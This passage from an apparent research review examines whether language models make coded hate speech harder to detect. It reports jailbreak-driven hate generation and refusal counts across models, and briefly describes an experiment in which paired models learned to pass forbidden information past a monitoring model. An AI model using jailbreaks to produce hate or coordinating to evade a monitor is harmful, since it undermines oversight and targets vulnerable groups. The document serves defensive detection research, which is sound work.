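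The mix of hateful and non-hateful texts also explains a good part of the drop in the replication's scores. Fewer of GPT-4's texts were hateful, so Perspective's F1 for hateful texts would have fallen from 0.93 to about 0.80 even if its error rates had been the same as on GPT-3.5's texts. Extra false alarms account for the remaining drop to 0.61.

The swearing probably came from the test itself, since the jailbreaks also told the models to swear. As a result, some of the harmless texts praise a group while swearing repeatedly. Few people write like that about Pacific Islanders or Buddhists, so a classifier trained on real posts will seldom have seen a swear word near a group's name in a friendly sentence. General language models share this weakness to some extent. Ye, Song and colleagues found in *Profanity as a cue* that several of them did worse on harmless text with swearing and on hateful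 text without it, as expected if they treat profanity as a sign of hate.

Shen and colleagues also note that GPT-4's texts were less readable and less natural, which may have confused the detectors. But TweetHate's macro F1 was nearly the same on both models' texts (0.840 and 0.824), so a detector can still classify such text well.

Becker and colleagues repeat the conclusion about newer models and extend it to GPT-5. But by their own count, GPT-5-nano wrote no hateful texts, so any mistakes the detectors made on its output must have been false alarms.

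### Refusals

The clearest change between the two studies is in what the models were willing to write. Each model received 1,836 requests.

| Model | Hateful texts, 2025 study | Hateful texts, 2026 study | Refusals, 2025 study | Refusals, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 | 335 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 | 789 | 1,137 |
| Vicuna 7B | 703 | 874 | 693 | 201 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 677 | 873 | 339 | 111 |
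| Dolly2 7B | 551 | 857 | 319 | 8 |
| OPT 6.7B | 310 | 742 | 703 | 24 |
| GPT-5-nano (2025) | – | 0 | – | 1,521 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (2025) | – | 0 | – | 1,520 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (2024) | – | 1,253 | – | 6 |

GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced nothing hateful, while Mistral-7B-Instruct produced 1,253 hateful texts and almost never refused. GPT-OSS has downloadable weights, as Mistral does, so an open model can refuse as reliably as one available only through a company's service. However, users can train GPT-OSS further, and neither study tested whether it would still refuse after that.

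The zeros show only that two jailbreaks known since before 2025 had stopped working on these models. Other methods might still have gotten hateful text out of them. The two newest OpenAI models wrote 315 and 316 harmless texts, close to the number of requests (306) that asked for something positive or neutral without a jailbreak. They probably answered those requests and refused nearly everything else, including harmless requests that came with a jailbreak.

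Mistral's total, by contrast, is surprisingly high. Only 918 of the requests sent to it asked for something negative, so at least 335 of the texts labelled as hateful came from requests for something positive or neutral. Either the jailbreaks made even those replies hostile, or some of the labels are wrong.

The counts for the older open models are not comparable between 2025 and 2026. Becker and colleagues used the same versions of Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT, and a model with fixed weights does not become more likely to write hate speech. Yet the number of hateful texts from OPT more than doubled, and its refusals nearly disappeared. The most likely reason is that people labelled the texts in 2025 and a language model labelled them in 2026.

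Zhang and colleagues' much larger study shows a similar spread between models. They sent 155,380 requests to each of eight models. Claude 3 Haiku (2024) gave a usable answer to 12.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) to 20.1%, GPT-4o-mini (2024) to 70.5% and Llama 3.1 8B (2024) to 99.2%. Half of the requests were for favourable views of a group, so Claude 3 Haiku must have turned down at least three quarters of those.

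Most usable answers were not hateful. Only 3.6% of GPT-4o-mini's answers and 18.7% of Llama's were rated hateful by at least four of six automatic judges. Refusals are thus a real obstacle for anyone relying on the big companies' models, but a small one for anyone willing to use an older open model. The newest model in either study dates from 2025, and nobody has published comparable counts for models released since.

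### Weak points of the replication

Becker and colleagues could not label 16,524 replies by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini to label them. On the original texts, it agreed with the human labels 86.4% of the time, and most of the disagreements were harmless texts it had labelled hateful. The team also labelled 900 of the new texts by hand. GPT-5-mini had found 92% of the hateful ones, but 21% of the texts it labelled hateful were harmless. If these error rates hold for the whole collection, the true number of hateful texts is about 4,300, rather than the 5,054 GPT-5-mini counted.

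The choice of judge may also affect the ranking of detectors. OpenAI's newer moderation model came first on the new texts with an F1 of 0.891, followed by Perspective with 0.835. On the original texts, which had human labels, TweetHate came first with 0.844 and the OpenAI model scored 0.838. Becker and colleagues suspect that the OpenAI model did so well on the new texts because the judge was also an OpenAI model and might make the same mistakes.

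The comparison with human labels is also a small test of GPT-5-mini as a detector. It scored an F1 of 0.865 on the original texts, higher than any dedicated detector in the replication. This is the only result in either study for a general language model judging posts against a written definition, and neither study included a guard model.

Thresholds are another difficulty. Shen and colleagues did not publish theirs, so Becker and colleagues had to ask for them. For the main comparison, Becker and colleagues gave each detector the threshold that produced its highest F1 on the texts being tested. A platform has to choose its threshold before it sees the posts, so these scores overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. The effect is largest for two of the open classifiers, HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain, whose F1 drops sharply outside a narrow range of thresholds.

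With the new thresholds, nearly all of the detectors also raised many false alarms on texts about gay people, but this problem disappeared when Becker and colleagues went back to the original results. They report that Perspective flagged 508 harmless texts in this category and 87 hateful ones. HateBench's design allows at most 324 replies about any one group, so the count must include texts from elsewhere or be a mistake. The pattern is still believable, because Shen and colleagues found that "gay" affected the verdicts of Perspective, OpenAI's endpoint and TweetHate more than any other word.

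The newer OpenAI model in the replication is a fixed version from September 2024, so others can repeat the test. However, the results are for a model that was two years old when the paper appeared.

Both studies also tested hateful text that software had altered to avoid detection. The classifiers missed most of it, though Becker and colleagues found that the original success rates were somewhat too high.

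### The missing test

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested the claim directly by giving a language model a subculture's slang (through instructions, sample posts or retrieval) and counting how many of the hateful outputs a classifier misses.

PersonaHate comes closest. Zhang and colleagues took hateful posts from /pol/, a 4chan board notorious for racism, and had GPT-4o describe the probable author of each. Eight language models then wrote short statements about the 34 groups in HateBench in the voices of a selection of these characters and of 1,000 general-purpose ones. The researchers created the resulting 791,283 texts to train better detectors.

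The models in this exercise received a description of a person but none of the person's posts. In the imitation studies, descriptions of a writer had almost no effect on how human the text seemed, and a summary of someone's opinions teaches a model few of a board's words. GPT-4o-mini used a smaller vocabulary in the voices of the /pol/ characters than in the general voices, with 2,847 different words per 1,000 texts against 3,412. This gives no sign that the board's slang came through, but it is weak evidence because a character obsessed with one subject will repeat himself.

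The labels are a bigger obstacle. A text counted as hateful only if at least four of six automatic judges classified it that way, and two of the six were moderation tools, OpenAI's endpoint and Llama Guard 3. Coded hate that most of the judges missed would have entered the collection labeled as harmless, so the collection cannot show when hate speech evades classifiers, though it may be useful for training.

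Zhang and colleagues checked the automatic labels by having three annotators read 400 texts. The majority judgment matched the automatic label for 87% of the texts, and for 98% of the 281 texts on which all three annotators agreed. The texts on which the annotators disagreed are the most likely to resemble coded hate. In a separate check, annotators took 59% of the machine-written texts for human writing, but the study did not test whether regular /pol/ users would have done the same.

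*Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) compares real tweets from several online communities with imitations by language models, which either saw examples in the prompt or received further training. In most communities, a toxicity detector gave the tweets from the models with further training scores closer to those of the real tweets than it gave the tweets from the prompted models.

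If that is also true of hateful slang, a faithful imitation would be about as hard to detect as the members' own posts. Language models would then increase the volume of coded hate and the number of people able to write it, but individual posts would be no harder to detect. The study measured toxicity, not hate, so this remains a hypothesis that needs a direct test.

### What a direct test needs

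Such a test has to separate the effect of the slang from the effect of the machine. Four sets of texts would do it.

| Texts | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Hateful posts by real members, in the group's slang | Baseline for how much coded hate a detector already misses |
| Plain-English versions of the same posts | Effect of the slang |
| Machine-written imitations with the same hostile content | Effect of the machine |
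| Harmless posts by real members, in the same slang | False positive rate |

Suppose that a detector catches 85% of the plain-language versions, 50% of the real slang posts and 48% of the machine-written imitations, and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless posts. Detection then falls by 35 percentage points with the slang and by only two more when a machine writes it. A study that tested only the imitations would correctly report that over half of machine-written slang evades detection, but this would be very misleading because half of the real slang does too. A test would need about 390 texts of each kind to reliably distinguish a detection rate of 50% from one of 40%, and more if many of them were variations on one post.

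Results on machine-written hate speech need a baseline because detectors already struggle with real posts. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) examines posts on Reddit and the Chinese network Weibo by fans of otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women. Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint did poorly on these posts, and general language models did much better. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that fully automated moderation of ordinary tweets would either remove a great deal of harmless material or leave up a substantial share of the hate, in every language tested.

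The harmless posts have to come from the same group and use the same words. The GPT-4 results show how easily a study can mistake false alarms for evasion. Tests of slang other than slurs need such posts too. Two classifiers tested in *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang checked by community members, rated some harmless terms from drag culture as toxic as reclaimed slurs. The researchers should also choose the detectors' thresholds beforehand, using separate posts, and publish the thresholds.

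The labels must come from people who know the group. A panel of language models is a poor substitute, since it could miss the same coded texts as the detectors. De Kock and colleagues graded word definitions with a method that could work here. Their experts saw the definitions of each word in random order, without knowing which set-up had produced them, and could mark a definition as partially correct. In a test of detectors, experts would read real and machine-written posts in random order and answer separately what each post means, whether it is hostile and whether a member of the group might have written it. If they can't tell what a machine-written post means, the imitation has failed, and a detector that doesn't flag it hasn't made an error.

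Members of the groups under attack should judge hostility as well. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected 40,000 toxicity judgements of 6,800 posts from people with a range of identities, arguing that a single correct label hides differences such as the use of reclaimed words. OpenAI's endpoint and its o4-mini model matched these labels poorly. But belonging to a targeted group doesn't teach anyone the private vocabulary of a hostile forum, so people who know that vocabulary are needed as judges too.

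Tests should cover the detectors that platforms could use now: general language models, guard models that accept a written policy, and commercial services, with the version and date recorded. Perspective will not be an option after this month. Every detector should receive the definition of hate that the judges used. Otherwise, a detector can be marked wrong for applying a different definition, which may have happened when Zhang and colleagues tested human posts about six recent topics. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 85.5% on hate against Asian people during the pandemic but 39.0% on posts about masks, and DeepSeek V4-Flash had 82.8% and 14.4%. Zhang and colleagues treat the low scores as missed hate. But most definitions don't count people who wear masks, or refuse to, as a protected group, just as they don't count "the elite" in SoftHateBench, so some of the misses may be correct.

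Researchers should also use current language models to write the imitations and report how often each model refused. A high evasion rate means something different when a model produced only a few texts than when it produced thousands.

Publication needs some care, because people could copy and post the texts that got past every detector. Becker and colleagues release their data only on request, as do Shen and colleagues, who also sent their draft and labelled texts to OpenAI, Jigsaw and the developers of the open detectors. Researchers who run a test with real slang could publish their detection rates in full and share the texts only with people who maintain detectors.

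## The trade-off between hiding a message and being understood

The tests so far mostly counted the hateful texts that detectors missed, and few checked how readers understood them. The third premise of the claim depends on texts both evading detectors and being understood. Research on conversation gives good reason to expect these two goals to conflict, because a disguise that confuses software can also confuse people.

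### Shared knowledge and the reader's effort

The psychologist Herbert Clark described conversation as a joint activity that depends on common ground. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines common ground as the knowledge, beliefs, perceptions and assumptions that a group of people believe they share. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) compare talking to playing a piano duet, which two people cannot begin without assuming a great deal of shared information.

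Some common ground comes from belonging to the same community. Doctors can say "infarction" to each other without explaining it, even if they have never met. The rest comes from experiences that particular people have shared. Regulars on a closed forum have both kinds, since they know the group's vocabulary and remember its old arguments.

Common ground reduces the effort needed to communicate. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, argue that speakers and listeners try to minimise their combined effort. A disguised word adds to that effort because the reader has to figure out what it replaced. A puzzled listener can ask during a conversation, but someone scrolling past a stranger's post usually won't bother, so the writer loses that reader.

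Writers may not always take the reader's effort into account. Davies (2006) coded the effort speakers put into their utterances in a set of dialogues, and found more evidence that people save their own effort than that they minimise the combined effort of speaker and listener. If that is also true online, writers will often choose disguises that are easy to write and hard to read.

### Two S-shaped curves

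Fillies and colleagues modeled this trade-off mathematically in May 2026. Besides the aims that define algospeak, they assume that the writer shares some common ground with the readers. They predict that as the writer alters more of the words, fewer readers recover the meaning and detectors flag the message less often.

They expect both declines to follow an S-shaped curve. A small amount of alteration makes little difference, then the share drops quickly, and finally it levels off near zero. For readers, the formula is:

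U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

U is the share of readers who understand the message, and d is the amount of alteration, which the experiment measures in words. The formula has two parameters:

- β is the amount of alteration at which half of the readers understand. When d equals β, the exponent is zero, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + 1), or one half.
- α sets how sudden the decline is. If β is 3 and α is 1, the share of readers who understand falls from 73% at two altered words to 27% at four. If α is 4, it falls from 98% to 2%.

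Fillies and colleagues use the name Majority Understandable Modulation for the threshold at β, beyond which most readers no longer understand the message. In one of their charts, they use the same name for a different quantity, the point at which most models stop detecting the messages.

Detection follows a second curve of the same shape. If detection falls before understanding does, there is a range in which the disguise works, but otherwise there is hardly any.

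### The experiment and one worked example

To test the model, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19, each 10 to 15 words long, which GPT-4o correctly classified as misinformation. One was that wearing a mask starves the brain of oxygen. A researcher then altered between one and five important words in each statement, in seven ways, which produced 700 items (20 × 5 × 7).

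Seven language models from 2024 and 2025 served as both detectors and readers: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B, Qwen3-VL 32B and Grok 4.1 Fast. As detectors, they judged each statement for misinformation three times, and the majority verdict counted. As readers, they tried to restore the altered words. A restoration counted as correct if it was more than 95% similar to the original.

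The researchers report that detection fell steadily in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and alteration type, and that recovery of the words fell steadily in 33. The S-shaped curve fitted most alteration types reasonably well, but each fit had only six points, one for each number of altered words from zero to five.

One of the seven types replaced words with code words. For GPT-4o-mini, detection halved at about 2.7 code words and recovery halved at about 0.85. The recovery curve was much steeper, with an α of about 5.5 against 1.5 for detection. The table gives values from the two fitted curves. Its last column multiplies the share of statements the detector missed by the share of words the reader recovered, as a rough estimate of how often the disguise worked.

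| Code words in the statement | Flagged | Recovered | Missed and recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 99% | 2% |
| 1 | 93% | 30% | 2% |
| 2 | 74% | under 1% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 39% | under 1% | under 0.1% |

The measured recovery after one code word was 40%, somewhat above the fitted curve. Using the measured figure would still bring the last column to only about 3%. With three code words, GPT-4o-mini missed most of the statements, but it could not recover the words either.

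The paper also lists the detection threshold for GPT-4o-mini as 3.7 in another table, without explaining the difference. With either number, recovery halved at fewer code words than detection did in all seven models, at 0.5 to 1.2 compared with 1.7 to 3.7. However, there may have been only six independent models, because the recovery thresholds for Ministral and Qwen are identical to four decimal places for five of the seven types of alteration, and two separately trained models would rarely agree so closely.

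Some disguises work differently from code words. With these, models stopped flagging statements whose words they could still restore, so a better detection method might have caught them.

### How far the result carries over

The code word result suggests that a heavily coded hateful post would confuse its readers before it got past the software, but there are several reasons to doubt that this holds in general.

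The reader was a language model that shared only general knowledge with the writer. No community used the code words, which a researcher had chosen for the experiment, so even a person would have had to guess their meaning. Fillies and colleagues say that the study needs to be repeated with human readers.

Restoring the exact words is also harder than understanding a message. If a code word replaced "oxygen" in the statement about masks, a reader might not guess the word but would still understand the claim that masks harm the brain. The 95% threshold would probably reject many synonyms too. The experiment therefore probably underestimates how much readers understand.

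This test may also overestimate detection because, like the main test in SoftHateBench, it had no harmless items, so a model was not penalized for flagging any oddly worded statement. GPT-4o-mini still flagged about three quarters of the statements with two code words, although it recovered almost none of those words, so it must have been responding to the rest of the sentence or to the strange wording. Fillies and colleagues suggest that models can flag unusual patterns without recovering the meaning. Real platforms are full of in-jokes and nonsense, so a detector that flagged strange wording would raise many false alarms. The instructions also directed the model to use its knowledge of COVID-19, which revealed the subject in advance.

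Correcting for these two problems would move the curves towards each other, because human readers would understand more than the experiment suggests and a detector with an acceptable false positive rate would catch less. The gap between 0.85 and 2.7 code words is therefore probably too wide, and with real readers the order of the two values might reverse.

How much of a message can be disguised before readers stop understanding it also depends on the subject. A false claim about masks can become unintelligible without the words for masks and oxygen. In a hateful sentence, the writer may need to disguise only the name of the group and can leave the hostility in plain language. A dog whistle doesn't look altered at all. The researchers say they have not tested whether their findings extend to hate speech.

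### Readers who already know the code

In the model's formula, α and β depend on the community, and β is larger when its members share more common ground. The threshold of 0.85 therefore applies to code words read by GPT-4o-mini, and the same words would have a different threshold with other readers.

Suppose that members of a group know the code, so that β rises from 0.85 to 4, while α and the detector stay the same. With three code words, nearly all members would understand the messages, and the detector would miss about 61% of them. Around 60% of the messages would then be both missed and understood, compared with almost none when the reader was GPT-4o-mini.

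Counting altered words does not make sense for a cryptolect, because members do not have to decode its vocabulary. To an incel, "Stacy" is an ordinary word. A post can therefore use more of the vocabulary without becoming harder for members to understand. Fillies and colleagues associate coded language with many alterations and low understanding, which is correct for the general public but not for the group.

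A post written in a cryptolect reaches fewer people, and because only members can read it, it cannot recruit strangers directly, as algospeak can. Fillies and colleagues argue that moderators benefit when harmful talk moves towards coded language, because its users must invent and teach a code, and newcomers must make an effort to learn it. This argument is sensible for propaganda, but it is less reassuring for a group whose members are planning harassment together, since they don't need a wider audience.

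Human experiments support the idea that shared history helps readers, but they also show that outsiders understand more than one might expect. *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (Boyce, Prystawski et al., 2025) used transcripts of a game in which one player describes abstract shapes and the others pick the right ones. Over repeated rounds, groups develop their own short names for the shapes. People who had not played read the transcripts and picked the right shape from 12 options 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% expected from guessing.

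In another experiment, Boyce and colleagues picked ten games in which the groups had developed particularly distinctive names. Outsiders who read a game's descriptions in their original order had about 2.2 times the odds of answering correctly compared with those who read them in random order. Having played in the game brought a larger advantage, about 4.4 times the odds, though some of that may reflect a difference in effort between players and outsiders.

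The players were not trying to hide anything, and choosing among 12 shapes is much easier than working out what a post means without a list of options. But Boyce and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by Clark and Schaefer in which pairs tried to conceal what they were talking about, and eavesdroppers could often still identify it. A private vocabulary therefore seldom hides its meaning completely, and a moderator who reads enough of a group's posts can probably learn a good part of it.

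Something similar may happen between language models that practise together. In *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models exchange forbidden information while another model checked their messages. Over 50 rounds, the pairs got better at both avoiding interruption and conveying the information. Part of the improvement in conveying information came from avoiding interruption, because an interrupted round scored zero. The models also rarely invented code words and only talked one to one, so we can infer little from this result about public posts or a real group's slang.

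### Disguised posts among game fans

*Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, the September 2026 study of romance game fans, provides the best evidence from a real community. On Weibo, toxic posts generally drew fewer comments than other posts, but disguised ones were an exception. The 16,700 toxic posts that contained slang, abbreviations, substituted characters or similar variations drew 26.76 comments on average, while the other 7,611 drew 8.37. Disguised posts were also reposted more than twice as often.

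The researchers suggest that Weibo makes toxic posts less visible and that disguised ones may escape this. If so, a disguise would bring attention without costing much understanding. But the study did not observe what Weibo's filters did, and other explanations fit the numbers just as well:

- **Slang counted as disguise.** Slang and memes were by far the most common variation. Fans who write in the community's slang are often addressing people who care about its quarrels, and they would get more replies even if there were no filter.
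- **Removed posts are missing.** The researchers excluded posts marked as deleted or removed. Users are more likely to report a blunt insult if many people see it, so the direct posts that survived may be the ones that few people noticed.
- **A language model chose the posts.** DeepSeek-V3, the 2024 model that labelled the Weibo posts, caught 80% of the toxic ones in a hand-labelled sample. Disguises that it could not read are missing from the data, and some of those probably puzzled human readers too and drew few comments.
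- **Some posts came from flare-ups.** In August 2024, after rappers mocked the games' players, the toxic share of posts in the general otome community on Weibo rose from 22% to 37%. Posts written during such a fight would attract many comments, and probably contain more slang, than posts from a quiet week.

Averages can also be misleading, because a few viral posts with thousands of comments can raise the mean for a whole group. A fairer comparison would match disguised and direct posts by author, topic and day, and include removed posts.

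The comments suggest that many fans understood the disguised posts, as one would expect of readers who share a vocabulary, though some comments may have come from people asking what a post meant. The study measured toxicity rather than hate speech. In the hand-labelled Weibo sample, 43% of the toxic posts attacked players, 34% attacked the games' developers, and 8% attacked identity groups such as women.

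The same study shows that a detector can acquire some of the common ground. With no examples in its prompt, DeepSeek-V3 caught 62% of the toxic Weibo posts, and 79% of the posts it flagged were toxic. With five examples from the community, those figures rose to 80% and 84%. This fits the earlier finding that sample posts help a model define incel terms. Examples from a community can thus shift the detector's curve as well as the readers'. Many of the posts that DeepSeek-V3 still missed contained wordplay or allusions that a fan would have recognised.

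## Defences that work on meaning

Sample posts from a community can help a detector classify a post by its meaning rather than by the words it contains, and other defences have the same aim. A detector with such a defence should give the same verdict when a post is reworded but its meaning stays the same. It should also change its verdict when a word appears in a different sense that makes a hostile post harmless.

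### A paired test

Testers can check both conditions with sets of four posts. The table shows one set and the verdicts of three crude detectors.

| Post | Correct verdict | Classifier that relies on group names | Same classifier plus a list of coded words | Program that flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack on "cosmopolitans" by a writer who blames Jewish people elsewhere in the thread | Flag | Pass | Flag | Flag |
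| The same attack, naming Jewish people | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| An article praising a cosmopolitan city | Pass | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| The same article, calling the city international | Pass | Pass | Pass | Flag |

The testers compare posts in pairs and count a pair as correct only if the detector judges both posts correctly. Comparing the two attacks, or the two articles, shows whether the verdict stays the same when the wording changes. Comparing the attack on "cosmopolitans" with the article that uses the same word shows whether the detector can distinguish the two senses. All three crude detectors fail the last comparison, including the program that flags everything and so has a perfect detection rate.

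Random guessing would get 25% of the same-word pairs right. A detector that catches 80% of hostile posts and passes 90% of harmless ones would get about 72% right if its errors were independent. A detector that reacts only to the word would get none of the pairs right.

People who know the group need to write the pairs. Putting a dog whistle into plain language removes its ambiguity and often makes it more hostile, so a detector could reasonably treat the two versions differently. Each post also needs enough surrounding text for a knowledgeable reader to tell what it means. Carpenter and colleagues came close to running both halves of the test on opioid slang, by separating the senses of "smack" and by swapping slang words for Pokémon names. Several of the studies below ran part of the test on hate speech, but none ran all of it.

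### Telling a model how people encode meanings

One defence is to describe to a general language model how people disguise words, in the hope that it will recognise disguised words it hasn't seen before. In 2024, Fillies and Paschke found that GPT-4 could decode 79.4% of established algospeak terms when shown the terms alone and 98.5% when also given an example sentence. But they took the terms from research literature, so GPT-4 may have read explanations of them in training.

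*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, June 2026) presents a much broader taxonomy. It sorts coded expressions by how a writer hides the meaning and how a reader recovers it, regardless of subject or purpose. Its 11 classes and 33 subclasses include altered spellings, words that sound alike, pictures, and ordinary words with a new agreed meaning. An expression can belong to several classes. For example, antifascists write "161" for Anti-Fascist Action by shortening the name to AFA and then replacing each letter with its position in the alphabet.

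To test the taxonomy, the researchers collected 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts, all written in English between October 2025 and May 2026. Two annotators checked each post for coded expressions and found them in 44.8%. Three language models then did the same task with the new taxonomy, one of four older taxonomies, or no taxonomy in the prompt. Every prompt included the same four examples. The researchers repeated the experiment on 800 Chinese restaurant reviews, both coded and ordinary, collected by Wan and colleagues, without adapting the taxonomy to Chinese. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

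| Model | English, no taxonomy | English, best older taxonomy | English, new taxonomy | Chinese, no taxonomy | Chinese, best older taxonomy | Chinese, new taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 80.5 | 84.3 | 58.3 | 66.4 | 70.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 83.2 | 71.9 | 76.9 | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.8 | 80.7 | 82.8 | 54.9 | 61.9 | 62.9 |

The new taxonomy gave the best results every time, though in English it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by only one point. The gains in Chinese were larger, partly because the models started with such low scores. Without help, DeepSeek barely beat the 51% that a program would score by labelling every review uncoded.

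Models performed worse with some older taxonomies than with no taxonomy. Firoozfar and colleagues attribute this to gaps in coverage. As evidence, they removed the new taxonomy's classes one at a time, and each removal lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 1.4 to 2.9 points. But the class for shifts between languages or scripts occurs in only 10 of the 2,000 posts, and removing it lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, or about 48 posts. Most of those posts cannot have contained such a shift, so GPT-5.4 was probably sensitive to any change in the prompt. Differences of a point or two between taxonomies therefore mean little.

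The taxonomy also made GPT-5.4 more likely to label expressions as coded. When asked to identify coded expressions, the model found 62.3% of them, up from 48.3%, but the share of its answers that were correct fell from 79.1% to 70.7%. Firoozfar and colleagues recommend the method for early screening and advise against using it to remove posts automatically.

Their main caution is that a coded expression is not necessarily hostile, as "161" shows, so someone still has to judge the harm. *Beyond Algorithmic Detection* (Agarwal and Falade, 2026) compared a language model's harm ratings of coded Reddit posts with the consensus of experts and found agreement of 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The posts came from discussions of climate change, so the result is weak evidence about hostility to a group.

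### Giving a classifier background knowledge

A taxonomy explains disguises in general, but understanding a particular post may require a specific fact, such as what a movement believes or whom a nickname refers to. Brook and Markov tried having a language model supply such facts in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (October 2025). Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote neutral background on each post, covering relevant people, events and implied meanings, without being told that a hate speech classifier would use it. A small classifier then took the post and the background together as input.

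The main test used 21,480 tweets from accounts of known hate groups, about a third of them implicitly hateful. The classifier's macro F1 was 0.72 on the post alone. It rose to 0.75 when the program converted the post and the background into numbers separately and then joined the results. Adding the background to the end of the post gave 0.73, and having Gemini rewrite the post to include the background gave 0.71. The average background was more than four times as long as the average post, so mixing the two probably obscured the post.

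The gain is much smaller than the one Su and colleagues got by stating a post's missing premise, but their premises contained explicit accusations against the group, which the background does not. An older method that used related concepts from a public database had already reached 0.74, so generated background improved on it by one point.

On a second collection, of internet memes, adding background information raised the score from 0.79 to 0.85. Gemini scored 0.86 when it classified the memes itself, so the extra classifier used more resources without improving the basic classification.

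Brook and Markov also counted the posts that the classifier judged correctly on their own but misjudged once it had background. In the tweet test, it missed 158 hateful posts this way. Many were short and openly violent, and the long neutral description seems to have diluted them. It also wrongly flagged 187 harmless posts. One writer had warned that joining a far-right movement ruins lives, and the classifier flagged the warning after the background explained the movement's ideology. Together, these errors affected about 8% of the test posts. Same-word pairs would expose this failure, since a warning about a movement and a recruiting post for it call for the same background.

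### Looking up unfamiliar terms

Gemini's background knowledge came from its training data, so it could not explain terms coined later. In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used web search to address this. They built SeTox by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, to recognise when a Chinese sentence might contain a new term or an old term in a new sense, search the web for it, and give a verdict with an explanation. The 1,595 training examples included 511 sentences with harmless new expressions, to keep the model from treating novelty itself as a sign of toxicity.

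The test had 490 toxic sentences, each with a term from the researchers' own lexicon, and 134 harmless sentences with new terms. The researchers checked beforehand which terms the small model already knew. The table gives detection rates in per cent.

| Detector | All toxic sentences | Sentences whose term the small model did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's moderation service | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud's service for user posts | 26.3 | 23.3 |
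| Qwen2.5-7B, without search or extra training | 62.1 | 52.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 91.8 | 91.5 |
| SeTox | 92.9 | 94.1 |

SeTox did as well on unknown terms as on known ones. Its overall accuracy implies that it flagged only 2 of the 134 harmless sentences. On ordinary toxic and harmless Chinese text, it scored about 93%, the same as before its training. It caught only five more toxic sentences than Gemini 3 Flash, so its main advantage is that it is a much smaller model. SeTox differs from plain Qwen2.5-7B in both the search and the extra training, so comparing the two cannot show how much each contributed.

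The lexicon contains 974 terms. The training set used 484 toxic sentences from it and the test set used 490, which total 974, so apparently none of the toxic terms in the test appeared in training. Qwen3-Max, a large language model, wrote the lexicon's example sentences, and people checked them. If the test used those sentences, as the numbers suggest, it is the only experiment in this group to combine unfamiliar slang with machine-written text. However, no model was imitating the members of a group.

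The test favours SeTox because the researchers admitted a term to the lexicon only if the top Google results revealed a toxic meaning. This rule keeps harmless words out of the lexicon, but it also means that a web search can explain every toxic term in the test. Private vocabulary from a closed forum would often fail that condition, and the results for a dog whistle may show only its ordinary meaning.

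The harmless sentences are also easier to classify than sentences that use the toxic terms in their ordinary senses would be. They appear to contain harmless new terms instead, such as an abbreviation for "forever the best". The lexicon includes a long-established Chinese expression for infidelity that literally means splitting one's legs. Using it in a sentence about a gymnast would show whether SeTox distinguishes the two meanings or reacts to the phrase. The lexicon is also broad, covering sexual euphemisms and crime as well as insults to groups.

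For closed groups, a platform would have to search its own archive instead. Looking things up can also lower detection, as the slang dictionary did in Crescenzi and colleagues' study.

### Finding new terms early

Moderators can also look for new coded terms before anyone reports them and add them to a glossary. They usually start from a list of known terms. In *Uncovering coded antisemitism online takes both human expertise and AI automation* (Religion News Service, 2026), researchers describe their pilot project, which began with 46 terms from the American Jewish Committee's glossary of antisemitism. Trained researchers reading social media posts identified 24 more. The search needs repeating because some terms, such as "Cultural Marxism", spread into general use, while others, such as a slogan that blamed Jewish people for COVID-19 vaccines, soon disappear.

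Software can extend such a list by looking for words that appear in similar surroundings. Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues (2024) proposed such a method for antisemitic terms in *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media*. The pipeline in *Coded term discovery for online hate speech detection* uses the same idea and gives human monitors each candidate term with the passages where it occurs. A preliminary study for that pipeline found that knowing the coded terms significantly improved hate speech detection.

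In *Making FETCH! Happen* (December 2024), Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues measured how hard it is for a program to find dog whistles it hasn't been given. They took the known dog whistles in a collection of posts, gave a program a fifth of them, and counted how many of the rest it could find. Their program, EarShot, looks for posts similar in meaning to those with the known terms. One version asks a language model to list the dog whistles in the similar posts. Another filters those posts with a hate speech classifier or a language model, then extracts keywords. The score, F0.5, is a version of F1 that gives precision more weight, because people have to check every suggestion. All figures are in per cent.

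| Collection | Version of EarShot | Precision | Share of terms found | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 Reddit posts, each with a dog whistle | Language model lists terms | 20.3 | 56.3 | 23.3 |
| About 300,000 posts from Gab | Filter, then keywords | 14.8 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| 7 million tweets | Filter, then keywords | 10.0 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| 7 million tweets | Language model lists terms | 0.9 | 60.3 | 1.2 |

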